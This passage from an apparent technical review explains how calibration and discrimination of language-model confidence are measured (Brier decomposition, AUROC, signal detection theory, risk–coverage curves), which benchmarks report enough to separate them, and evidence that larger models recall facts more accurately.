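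Choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer. For open questions, Yang and colleagues pool the answers of two models and ask each model to rate all of them. Both models are then scored on the same answers, but the pool changes with each pair, so scores from different pairs aren't comparable. A model may also favour its own answer over a better one.

### Dividing resolution by uncertainty

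If a study has only each model's confidence in its own answers, it can at least account for how accuracy limits resolution. A model with accuracy a can't have a resolution above a(1 − a). A model with 95% accuracy that identifies all its errors therefore has a resolution of only 0.0475. Model B from the earlier example, with 60% accuracy, has a resolution of 0.09 even though it is far worse at separating its correct answers from its errors.

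Normalised resolution corrects for this:

Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² / ȳ(1 − ȳ).

This ratio is the share of the variation in correctness that confidence accounts for, so it is 1 for the perfect judge, 0.375 for Model B and 0 for the model that always gives 0.9. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats the denominator as a benchmark that a useful forecast's Brier score should fall below.

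Small samples still inflate normalised resolution. Sorting n answers at random into K bins gives an average of (K − 1)/(n − 1), or 0.09 for 100 answers in ten bins. This bias is the same at every accuracy, so it is easy to subtract, but the noise is harder to remove. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, its confidence on one or two of the five errors can change the result considerably.

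### AUROC and the mix of questions

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They were comparing stated confidence, which is often badly scaled, with agreement among a few samples, which can take only a few values.

The proportion of right answers doesn't by itself affect AUROC. If a researcher discards right answers at random, the rest have the same spread of confidence, so AUROC stays the same on average. But models lose accuracy on hard questions rather than at random, and this does affect AUROC.

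Suppose a model's confidence depends only on whether a question is easy or hard. It assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and assigns 0.3 on hard questions and gets 30% right. Model B is this model on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. In the table below, only the mix of easy and hard questions changes.

| Easy questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Normalised resolution |
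|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Using the same test for every model doesn't solve this, because a question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. As a model grew, its score could rise from 0.62 to 0.81 and then fall to 0.70, as in the table, without any change in how well it judges answers to questions of a given difficulty.

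Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. Their AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where their accuracy was half as high. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, judged by the errors of 5,226 other models, their AUROC was only 0.54.

When Grimbly dropped easy English questions to bring accuracy down to the level in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. When it compared the languages within bands of equal English difficulty, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the measure of difficulty and the weights. Both adjustments remove credit for the useful ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, because matching accuracy discards the easy questions and the bands compare only questions of similar difficulty. Both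 also rely on a question's difficulty in English, which is a poor guide to its difficulty in an African language. The fairest way to compare models of different sizes is to report AUROC both for the whole test and within bands of difficulty, and to state who or what set the bands.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates an observer's ability to discriminate from their readiness to say yes. Suppose a model judges whether statements such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" are true. Its hit rate H is the share of true statements that it calls true, and its false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that it calls true. The theory treats the model's evidence as a single number that follows a bell curve, with a higher average for true statements. The model answers "true" when the evidence passes a threshold.

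Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model with hit and false-alarm rates of 84% and 16% has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. A second model, with rates of 50% and 2.3%, also has a d′ of 2 but a criterion of 1. If half of the statements are true, the first model is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, even though they discriminate between true and false statements equally well.

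The same formulas can describe willingness to answer. H becomes the share a model answers of the questions it would get right, and F the share it answers of those it would get wrong. If each of these two models would get 60 of 100 questions right, the first gives about 50 right answers and six wrong ones, while the second gives 30 right answers and one wrong one. The second makes fewer false claims only because it declines more often. Measuring H and F requires knowing what a model would have answered if it couldn't decline.

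Servajean and Servajean (2026) showed in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a prompt can move the criterion. They gave three language models tasks with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, and warned that one of the responses was risky. GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when the warning concerned one response and above 0.6 when it concerned the other. Sensitivity usually stayed about the same, but in one comparison GPT-5's sensitivity (d′) differed by 41%, so sensitivity and the criterion aren't always independent in practice.

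When the evidence is far from the threshold, confidence should be high and errors rare, so d′ limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Another measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 if the model's confidence reflects all the evidence behind its decision, and less than 1 if it reflects only some of it.

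AUROC doesn't make this correction. For an ideal observer with a criterion of 0 and equal numbers of true and false statements, the theory predicts:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 1 |

The observer uses its evidence perfectly in every row, and AUROC rises only because the evidence improves. Users would still benefit because errors are easier to find, but the rise wouldn't show that the model had become more aware of its own limits.

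In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9, while the ratio meta-d′/d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC on one task than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had on another. None of the three tasks tested factual knowledge. The ratio also relies on the bell curves having equal widths, and researchers have recently questioned whether it is fully independent of d′. It requires a choice between two responses, which open questions don't provide.

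### Information about correctness

Cacioli uses a measure that also works for open questions. It is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the entropy of correctness:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about whether an answer is right once the confidence is known. Dividing it by the initial uncertainty gives a ratio that is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines correctness. The numerator and denominator are the resolution and uncertainty terms of the logarithmic score, so the ratio is normalised resolution with a different scoring rule. For Model B it is 0.205/0.673, or 0.30.

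It therefore has the same weakness as normalised resolution. For the model that can only tell easy questions from hard ones, it is 0.11 when 10% of the questions are easy, 0.30 when half are, and 0.20 when 90% are. Small samples also inflate it, so Cacioli shuffled the confidences 2,000 times and subtracted the average result.

On trivia questions, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had values between 0.15 and 0.30. Dividing by entropy made little difference because their accuracies ranged only from 48% to 63%, and entropy hardly changes over that range. Ranking the models by AUROC gave the same order. The division would matter more in a comparison with a model at 95% accuracy, where entropy is less than a third of its value at 50%.

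Grading errors had a much larger effect. Cacioli's automatic grader missed right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected it, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its normalised information fell from 0.33, the highest of the four models, to 0.21, the third highest. Such errors can affect every measure that depends on whether a model's own answers are right.

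### Why temperature can't raise accuracy

Temperature rescaling can make a model's probabilities sharper or flatter, but it can't make its top choices more accurate. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be the probabilities of a question's options. A temperature T, which must be positive, replaces each πⱼ with

πⱼ^(1/T) / Σᵢ πᵢ^(1/T).

Rescaling keeps the options in the same order of probability, because raising non-negative numbers to a positive power preserves their order and every option is then divided by the same number. The top option on each question therefore stays the same, and so does the model's accuracy. This holds even if each question has its own temperature.

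*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also observed that temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that among rescalings that are linear in the log probabilities, only temperature scaling preserves the top option for every input. Temperature can still change how questions rank by confidence, and thus change AUROC. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.789 at a temperature of about 15 in one experiment on networks that weren't language models.

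If larger models differed from smaller ones only in temperature, they would all get the same multiple-choice score. A higher score means that the model ranks the options differently on at least some questions. The score alone doesn't show why, since the model may have memorised the test answers during training or learned that the longest option is often right.

Recalibration can also raise accuracy without adding knowledge if it treats the options differently. Suppose a model favours whichever option is labelled A, and gives options A to D probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 on a question whose answer is B. Multiplying every A probability by 0.8 and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 makes B the top option. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) describes a method that can make this kind of adjustment because it fits a separate temperature and offset for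 each class. Grimbly's experiments guard against position bias by asking each question several times, with every option appearing once in every position.

The proof also assumes that the model's answer is its top option. Chatbots often sample their answers instead, and temperature then does affect accuracy. If the right option has a probability of 0.4 and three others have 0.2 each, sampling picks the right one 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that to 57%, although the model itself is unchanged. Sampling also makes the outcome random. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that if a model answers a question correctly with probability μ, the expected Brier penalty for a confidence of s is (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The second term comes entirely from the sampling, so a fair comparison has to use the same sampling procedure for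 every model or estimate μ from repeated answers.

Longer answers are another exception, because language models apply temperature to each word or word fragment in turn, not to the whole answer. Suppose a first word with a probability of 0.55 leads to two equally likely answers, and another first word with a probability of 0.45 leads to only one. That single answer is the most probable, at 0.45 against 0.275 for each of the others. At a temperature of one quarter, its probability falls to 0.31 and theirs rise to 0.35 each.

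## Which evaluations report enough to tell calibration from discrimination?

Calibration, resolution and AUROC can all be computed from the same list of answers, with a confidence and a grade for each. Few evaluations publish that list. Most publish only one or two averages, which limits what others can work out about the model.

The table covers common kinds of evaluation, including two tests that come up repeatedly. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 very hard academic questions, many of which need reasoning as well as recall. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. "No" in the last column means that each model is scored only on its own answers.

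| Evaluation | Published figures | Calibration recoverable? | Error discrimination recoverable? | Outcomes fixed across models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only tests | Share of right answers | No | No | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Accuracy and calibration error | Yes, approximately | No | No |
| SimpleQA grades | Shares right, wrong and not attempted | No | Only within wide limits | No |
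| SimpleQA confidence curves | Success rate at each confidence level | Only with the number of answers at each level | Only with the same numbers | No |
| Studies reporting ECE and AUROC | Both, usually with accuracy | Average gap only | AUROC yes, resolution no | Usually not |
| Studies that add the Brier score | All of the above and the Brier score | Within limits | AUROC yes, resolution within limits | Usually not |
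| Risk–coverage curves | Error rate at each share of questions answered | No | Yes | No |
| Tests that penalise wrong answers | Net score | No | No | No |
| Multiple-choice tests with full probabilities | Probability of every option on every question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Grades without confidence

An accuracy of a gives only the uncertainty term of the Brier score, a(1 − a). SimpleQA's three grades add some information about when a model declines to answer. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) applied these grades to nine models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge graded a response as correct if it contained the key information in the reference answer and didn't contradict it, incorrect if it gave a wrong answer, even a hedged one, and not attempted if it was vague or evasive.

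Gemma2-9B-it, a small Google model, got 5.5% of the questions right and 61.2% wrong, and didn't attempt the other 33.3%, so it was right on 8% of its attempts. The published grades don't show how many of the declined questions it would have got right. If it would have got 8% of them right too, its refusals were no better than random, and treating an attempt as high confidence and a refusal as low confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5. If it would have got all of them wrong, it avoided a third of the questions without losing any right answers, and the AUROC is 0.68.

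Developers' own reports have the same problem when they give only grades. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. This could happen if the model had only become more ready to answer, with no change in its knowledge or its ability to recognise errors.

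In addition to grading answers on SimpleQA, OpenAI asked models to state their confidence and plotted accuracy against it. Such a curve shows the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, but not how many answers are at that level. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 30% of the time when it is 0.3. Its resolution is 0.09 if half of its answers are at each level, as for Model B, but only 0.004 if 99% of them are at 0.9.

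*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) supplies the missing counts for newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. For each range of stated confidence, it gives the number of answers, their accuracy and their average confidence, which is enough to apply Murphy's identity approximately. The result is coarse because most answers have a stated confidence between 90 and 100, and the table doesn't show whether an answer at 99 was more likely to be correct than one at 91. The test also has models work as agents, so it doesn't measure factual recall.

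### What a calibration error leaves open

In the exam introduced by *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), models are prompted to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, another model, o3-mini, grades the answer, and the leaderboard reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error beside accuracy. To compute this error, one groups answers by confidence, squares the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring the published error therefore recovers the calibration term, apart from the effects of grouping.

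Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is third on the leaderboard, has an accuracy of 46.44% and a calibration error of 51, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its calibration term is thus about 0.26 and its uncertainty 0.25. Two completely different patterns of confidence would produce these figures:

- The model states about 97% for every answer. Its resolution is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.51.
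- The model states 100% for every right answer and about 70% for every wrong one. Its resolution is 0.25, the highest possible, its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score is 0.26.

In the second case, a user could find every error by rejecting answers with stated confidence below 100%. The entry just above Gemini on the leaderboard has almost the same accuracy, 46.50%, and a calibration error of 20. That model is much better calibrated, but it could be stating about 67% confidence every time, which would give it a Brier score of 0.29. Readers can't tell from the two published figures which model is better at recognising its errors, or even which has the better Brier score. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.12% but doesn't report a calibration error.

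*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines why calibration error on the exam fell from 83 for OpenAI's o1 to 34 for the later o3. o3's stated confidence averaged 55%, compared with 93% for o1, and its values were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. But its accuracy did not visibly rise with its confidence. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidences with random numbers, the calibration error was 36, which was not significantly worse.

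These errors mostly reflect the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 35 points for o3 and 85 for o1. Both differences are slightly larger than the published errors, which can't happen if both averages and the RMS error cover the same answers. Calibration terms recovered from the leaderboard are therefore only approximate.

The way the organisers chose the exam's questions also affects its calibration errors. A question with an exact answer qualified only if several frontier models answered it incorrectly, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed the difficulty filter. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. Scale Labs calls early results, with calibration errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%, "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination in all measured models". Some of that overconfidence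 comes from the selection for the models used in the filtering. The effect should be weaker for later models that make different mistakes.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) retests eight frontier models on a version of HLE with corrections to faulty questions and answers. It again reports accuracy and calibration error, so it is no easier to work out how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

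Reporting ECE without a measure of discrimination causes a similar problem. In a second experiment, Chhikara gave models the right answer to each SimpleQA question alongside three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Chhikara concludes that explicit options help recalibrate confidence, but more likely confidence barely changed and accuracy rose closer to it, because choosing from four options is easier than recalling an answer. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum averaged 0.82 across the nine models without options and 0.80 with them.

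### Several measures on the same answers

Some researchers report ECE together with AUROC or the Brier score for this reason. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), Müller, Popovič and colleagues warn that ECE can be low just because a model's confidences cluster near its average accuracy, as Model A's did. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) likewise interprets ECE only together with the Brier score and AUROC, for models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

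*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* shows that two confidence signals can have similar discrimination but very different calibration. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested several signals on MATH, a set of advanced maths problems. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.795 and an ECE of 0.158. The probability of the entire response had almost the same AUROC, 0.790, but an ECE of 0.500, because long responses have tiny probabilities. A table with only ECE would not have shown that the second signal separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well as the first.

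AUROC and ECE together still don't give the terms of the Brier score, because AUROC isn't resolution and ECE doesn't square the gaps. Adding the Brier score and accuracy helps, because rearranging Murphy's identity gives

resolution = calibration term + a(1 − a) − Brier.

The calibration term is at least the square of the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which sets a minimum for resolution but can leave a wide range of possible values. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model forecast its own success on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average forecast was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. Uncertainty was 0.093 and the calibration term was at least 0.264, so resolution was between 0.006 and 0.093, which is nearly the whole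 possible range.

The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were still somewhat useful for deciding which conjectures to try first, although an estimate based on nine successes is imprecise. The forecasts concerned research problems rather than factual answers, but they show that a model can rank its chances fairly well while greatly overstating them.

A few designs also keep the outcomes the same. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) asks models about the same graded response in six languages. Accuracy and the uncertainty term of the Brier score are identical in all six, so any difference in the Brier score must come from the confidence. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of estimating confidence in the same answers. The best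 AUROC, 0.672, and the best ECE, 0.148, came from different methods.

### Are the two measures correlated across models?

Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well models were calibrated and how well they discriminated, which makes it matter more when an evaluation publishes only a calibration error. Across nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between ECE and AUROC averaged −0.147 over three datasets. Since a lower ECE is better, the negative sign means the two tended to improve together, but only very weakly.

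The datasets were GSM8K (school maths), MATH and BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks), none of which tests short factual questions. Li and colleagues measured confidence with their own method, which estimates the probability of the final answer from the steps of working that influenced it most. Nine models are also too few for a firm conclusion. With nine points, a single coefficient of −0.147 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.57. Averaging over three datasets narrows the interval somewhat, but the same nine models appear in each.

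Li and colleagues also discarded answers until half were right and half were wrong. This leaves AUROC the same on average, but it can make an accurate, well-calibrated model look overconfident, as can the reweighting that Yang and colleagues tried. The balancing probably also explains why Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.760 between accuracy and ECE, which they take to mean that more accurate models are worse calibrated. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons between pairs of models, however, ECE tended to be lower where accuracy was higher.

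*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) adds evidence that calibration and discrimination are separate. It compared rankings under many measures in several languages. Discrimination measures largely agreed with one another, but calibration measures tended to disagree with the discrimination measures. The exception was the calibration slope, which describes how steeply success rises with confidence. Its agreement with the discrimination measures makes sense, because the slope is zero when confidence carries no information about success.

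The correlation Li and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence about factual questions, but the Gemini example doesn't depend on it. Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show whether a particular model's confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong.

### Risk–coverage curves and penalties

A risk–coverage curve shows a model's error rate (risk) as it answers a growing share of the questions (coverage), starting with those on which it is most confident. Models B and C have the same curve, with a risk of 10% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage, although B is perfectly calibrated and C is overconfident. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it contains no information about calibration.

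However, a complete risk-coverage curve contains everything needed to calculate AUROC. Let a be the model's accuracy on all the questions. At coverage c and risk r, the model has answered a share c(1 − r)/a of the questions it would get right and cr/(1 − a) of those it would get wrong. Plotting the first share against the second at every coverage gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The isotonic method described earlier also uses only the order of the answers by confidence, so it can recover a discrimination term from a complete curve.

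A single number summarizing the curve is less informative than the curve itself, but it usually ranks methods much as AUROC does. One such number, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much of the possible reduction in errors a model achieves by rejecting its least confident answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) collects rank correlations between this ratio and AUROC from earlier work, including 0.98 on TriviaQA. Grimbly reports a related measure, the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, along with accuracy, ECE and AUROC for all seven models.

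Tests that penalise wrong answers, such as Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, are meant to make declining worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ and declining earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. But the net score alone doesn't separate knowledge from caution. On 100 questions with a penalty of 1, a model that gets 40 right and 30 wrong and declines the rest scores 10, as does one that gets 10 right and declines the rest. Repeating the test with several penalties would give several points on the risk–coverage curve and show whether the model's readiness to answer changes with the penalty as it should.

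Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that such penalties treat all answers above the threshold alike. Burns instead scores the probabilities of every option, including "I don't know":

score = (p_right − P_wrong)(1 − p_don't know).

Here P_wrong is the total probability of the wrong options. The measure distinguishes a model that leans towards declining from one that leans towards a wrong answer, but it isn't a proper score, because a model can do better on average by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers, one with a 70% chance of being right. Assigning them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.16 on average, while assigning 1 and 0 scores 0.4. Burns' stated aim is trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities, but training a model on this score could make it overstate its confidence.

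### The records a full decomposition needs

The option probabilities behind Burns' score would be far more useful than the score itself, since anyone could compute both calibration and resolution from them. For open questions, the smallest sufficient set of records is:

- **A confidence for each question**, before rounding or grouping, with a note of how the researchers obtained it.
- **A grade for each answer**, right or wrong.
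- **A forced answer wherever the model declined**, with its own grade and confidence. Without it, nobody can tell whether Gemma's refusals avoided errors or lost right answers.
- **The same questions for every model**, with identifiers that let researchers match them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had to drop about 6.5% of responses, mostly because they were empty or repetitive, which left 44,409 test answers for one model and 50,792 for another. Comparisons between those models should use only the questions that both answered.

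These records are enough to decompose each model's Brier score and to compute its AUROC within bands of difficulty. Comparing models on the same outcomes also requires each model to give a confidence for the same candidate answers, such as both "Canberra" and "Sydney", regardless of which it would have chosen.

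## Do larger models tell true answers from false ones better?

If larger models sound better but are not correct more often (Claim A), their accuracy on factual questions should barely rise as they grow. To test this, models have to answer from memory, because tools would hide most differences in what they know. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, reports near-perfect scores once models can use tools.

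### Accuracy within model families

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against databases such as Google Scholar. Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The task is suitable for testing Claim A because an invented reference can look exactly like a real one.

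The main analysis covers 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by 0.22 to 0.24. The increase for Qwen was 0.37, but that estimate is based on three models, the smallest of which scored close to 0. The service fully verified 30% of the references from Llama with 8 billion parameters and couldn't verify 42% at all. For Llama with 405 billion parameters, the figures were 72% and 13%.

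Even the smallest models produced text that looked like references, but larger models gave more references to papers that exist. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book with different years. Qwen3 8B used "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics.

More convincing fake references probably don't explain the higher scores. Human reviewers rated 288 of the references and found no invented ones that the service had accepted as real. They disagreed with the service on 17, all of them real papers that it had failed to confirm. One of the paper's five authors co-founded the service, but the other four carried out this check.

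Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar rise on 1,311 short factual questions. Across 93 open models from 19 developers, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Many of the questions are about the year an institution was founded. There are about 500 plausible years, so a model that had only become better at giving plausible answers would almost always be wrong.

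Part of this rise comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing capability, and dropped about 15% because a weaker model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong. Dropping these questions favours larger models. Smith and colleagues didn't filter their topics this way and still found a steady rise, so the selection can't be the whole explanation.

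Li also checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The upper bound is about four points a year, so the gains in this test came mainly from size. But refusals count as wrong answers here, so a newer model that refuses more often would score lower even if it knew just as much.

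### Rare facts

Larger models gain most on facts that are neither very common nor very rare. A tenfold increase in size added only seven points on the easiest of Li's seven levels, because small models already answered most of those questions. It added 30 points on the fourth level and two on the hardest.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula that combines model size with how much has been written about a topic:

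score = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the score between 0 and 1. For climate change, a topic with 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, it gives the same two models 0.04 and 0.35. The ratio of the coefficients implies that a model has to be about twice as large to score as well on a topic with a tenth as many works.

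The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. Smith and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so the number of works is only a stand-in for how often a fact appears in it. Still, the pattern also appears within topics. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model also recalled less famous papers.

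This dependence on frequency could arise because models favour familiar, plausible-sounding answers or because they learn facts that texts repeat. Familiarity depends on how often texts mention Sydney at all, whereas learning the fact depends on how often they name Canberra as Australia's capital. As models grow, their success extends to less-cited papers, which fits learning better because familiarity alone would keep favouring the famous ones.

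### The right subject with the wrong details

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways of getting facts wrong. The test picks random entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts a model to write an overview of each in about 200 words, including three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. An automated check first compares the response with a description of the subject. If they don't match, the model has described the wrong thing, which is called an entity error. If they do match, a second check marks each of the three facts as right or wrong.

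| Models | Entity errors | Detail errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average of models with 8–32 billion parameters | 54.75% | 51.5% |
| Average of larger proprietary models | 11.91% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.64% | 52.46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.88% | 27.46% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 49.56% | 52.32% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 22.74% | 42.36% |

Entity errors were 78% lower in the proprietary models than in the small ones, and detail errors were 48% lower. The two groups differ in data and training as well as size, but the reductions are nearly the same between the two Llama 3.1 models, which belong to the same family and generation.

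The smaller fall in detail errors understates the improvement. The test checks details only if a response is about the right subject, so small models are mostly checked on easier subjects, while large models are also checked on harder ones. When they didn't decline to answer, the small models got roughly 22% of the requested facts right and the larger proprietary models roughly 64%, as estimated by multiplying the success rates for subject and detail.

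The remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. In about 40% of the stronger models' responses, exactly one of the three facts was wrong. A reader who recognises the subject and sees two correct facts has little reason to doubt the third. This supports the critics' worry about convincing errors, even though the models are much more accurate overall.

Larger models don't always make fewer entity errors. Qwen2.5 72B had an entity error rate of 54.96%, about the same as the small models. The automated entity check agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

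### Probabilities over fixed options

A multiple-choice test shows how a model divides its probability between true and false answers. In 2022 the BIG-bench project tested models on 204 tasks from 450 contributors and found that accuracy improved with model size but remained poor. Later work has looked more closely at the probabilities.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that as training compute grows, models typically assign more probability to both the right option and the wrong ones. This is the pattern we would expect if models were getting better at recognizing plausible answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, a larger model would give more probability to both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and less to text that doesn't answer the question. Whether accuracy improves depends on which of the two gains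 more.

On hard questions, a wrong option can at first gain more probability than the correct one as models grow. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a "distracted phase" between guessing and answering correctly, in which a model prefers a particular wrong option. The invented numbers below show how this affects the multi-option Brier score, where lower is better.

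| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Large | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Claim A describes the change from the small model to the medium one quite well, but it fails at the next increase in size. A study that tested nothing larger than medium-sized models could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about hard questions.

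Sharper probabilities alone are weak evidence that a model tells true answers from false ones better, because lowering the temperature would also sharpen them without raising accuracy. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) finds that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters concentrates its probability on fewer options than one with 8 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 32-billion-parameter model does so more than either the 7- or the 72-billion one.

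Accuracy does, however, set limits on resolution. Take a four-option test on which each position is right equally often. If the option that a model ranks first is also the one most likely to be right, its resolution must lie between

4/3 × (a − 0.25)² and a − 0.25,

where a is its accuracy. The minimum is the resolution of the model that always gave 0.9 in the earlier example. The maximum applies when, for example, it knows some answers for certain and guesses blindly on the rest. At 50% accuracy the range is 0.08 to 0.25, and at 80% it is 0.40 to 0.55. The ranges don't overlap, so a model family that improved this much would have to gain resolution, whatever happened to its calibration.

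### Reading truth from a model's activations

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested whether a probe could distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. They built pairs of statements from Wikidata that differ only in the answer. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the United States Marine Corps. Each false answer is true of someone or something else, so it is the right type of answer.

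They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using up to a million labelled statements for each model, and measured the error as 1 − AUROC, here for true and false statements rather than a model's own answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. It closely followed a power law,

error = 0.147 × N^(−0.216),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.86, so halving the error takes a model about 25 times as large. The other families also followed power laws, with different exponents:

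| Family | Sizes tested | Largest size ÷ smallest | Exponent | Error multiplied by, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | 0.89 |

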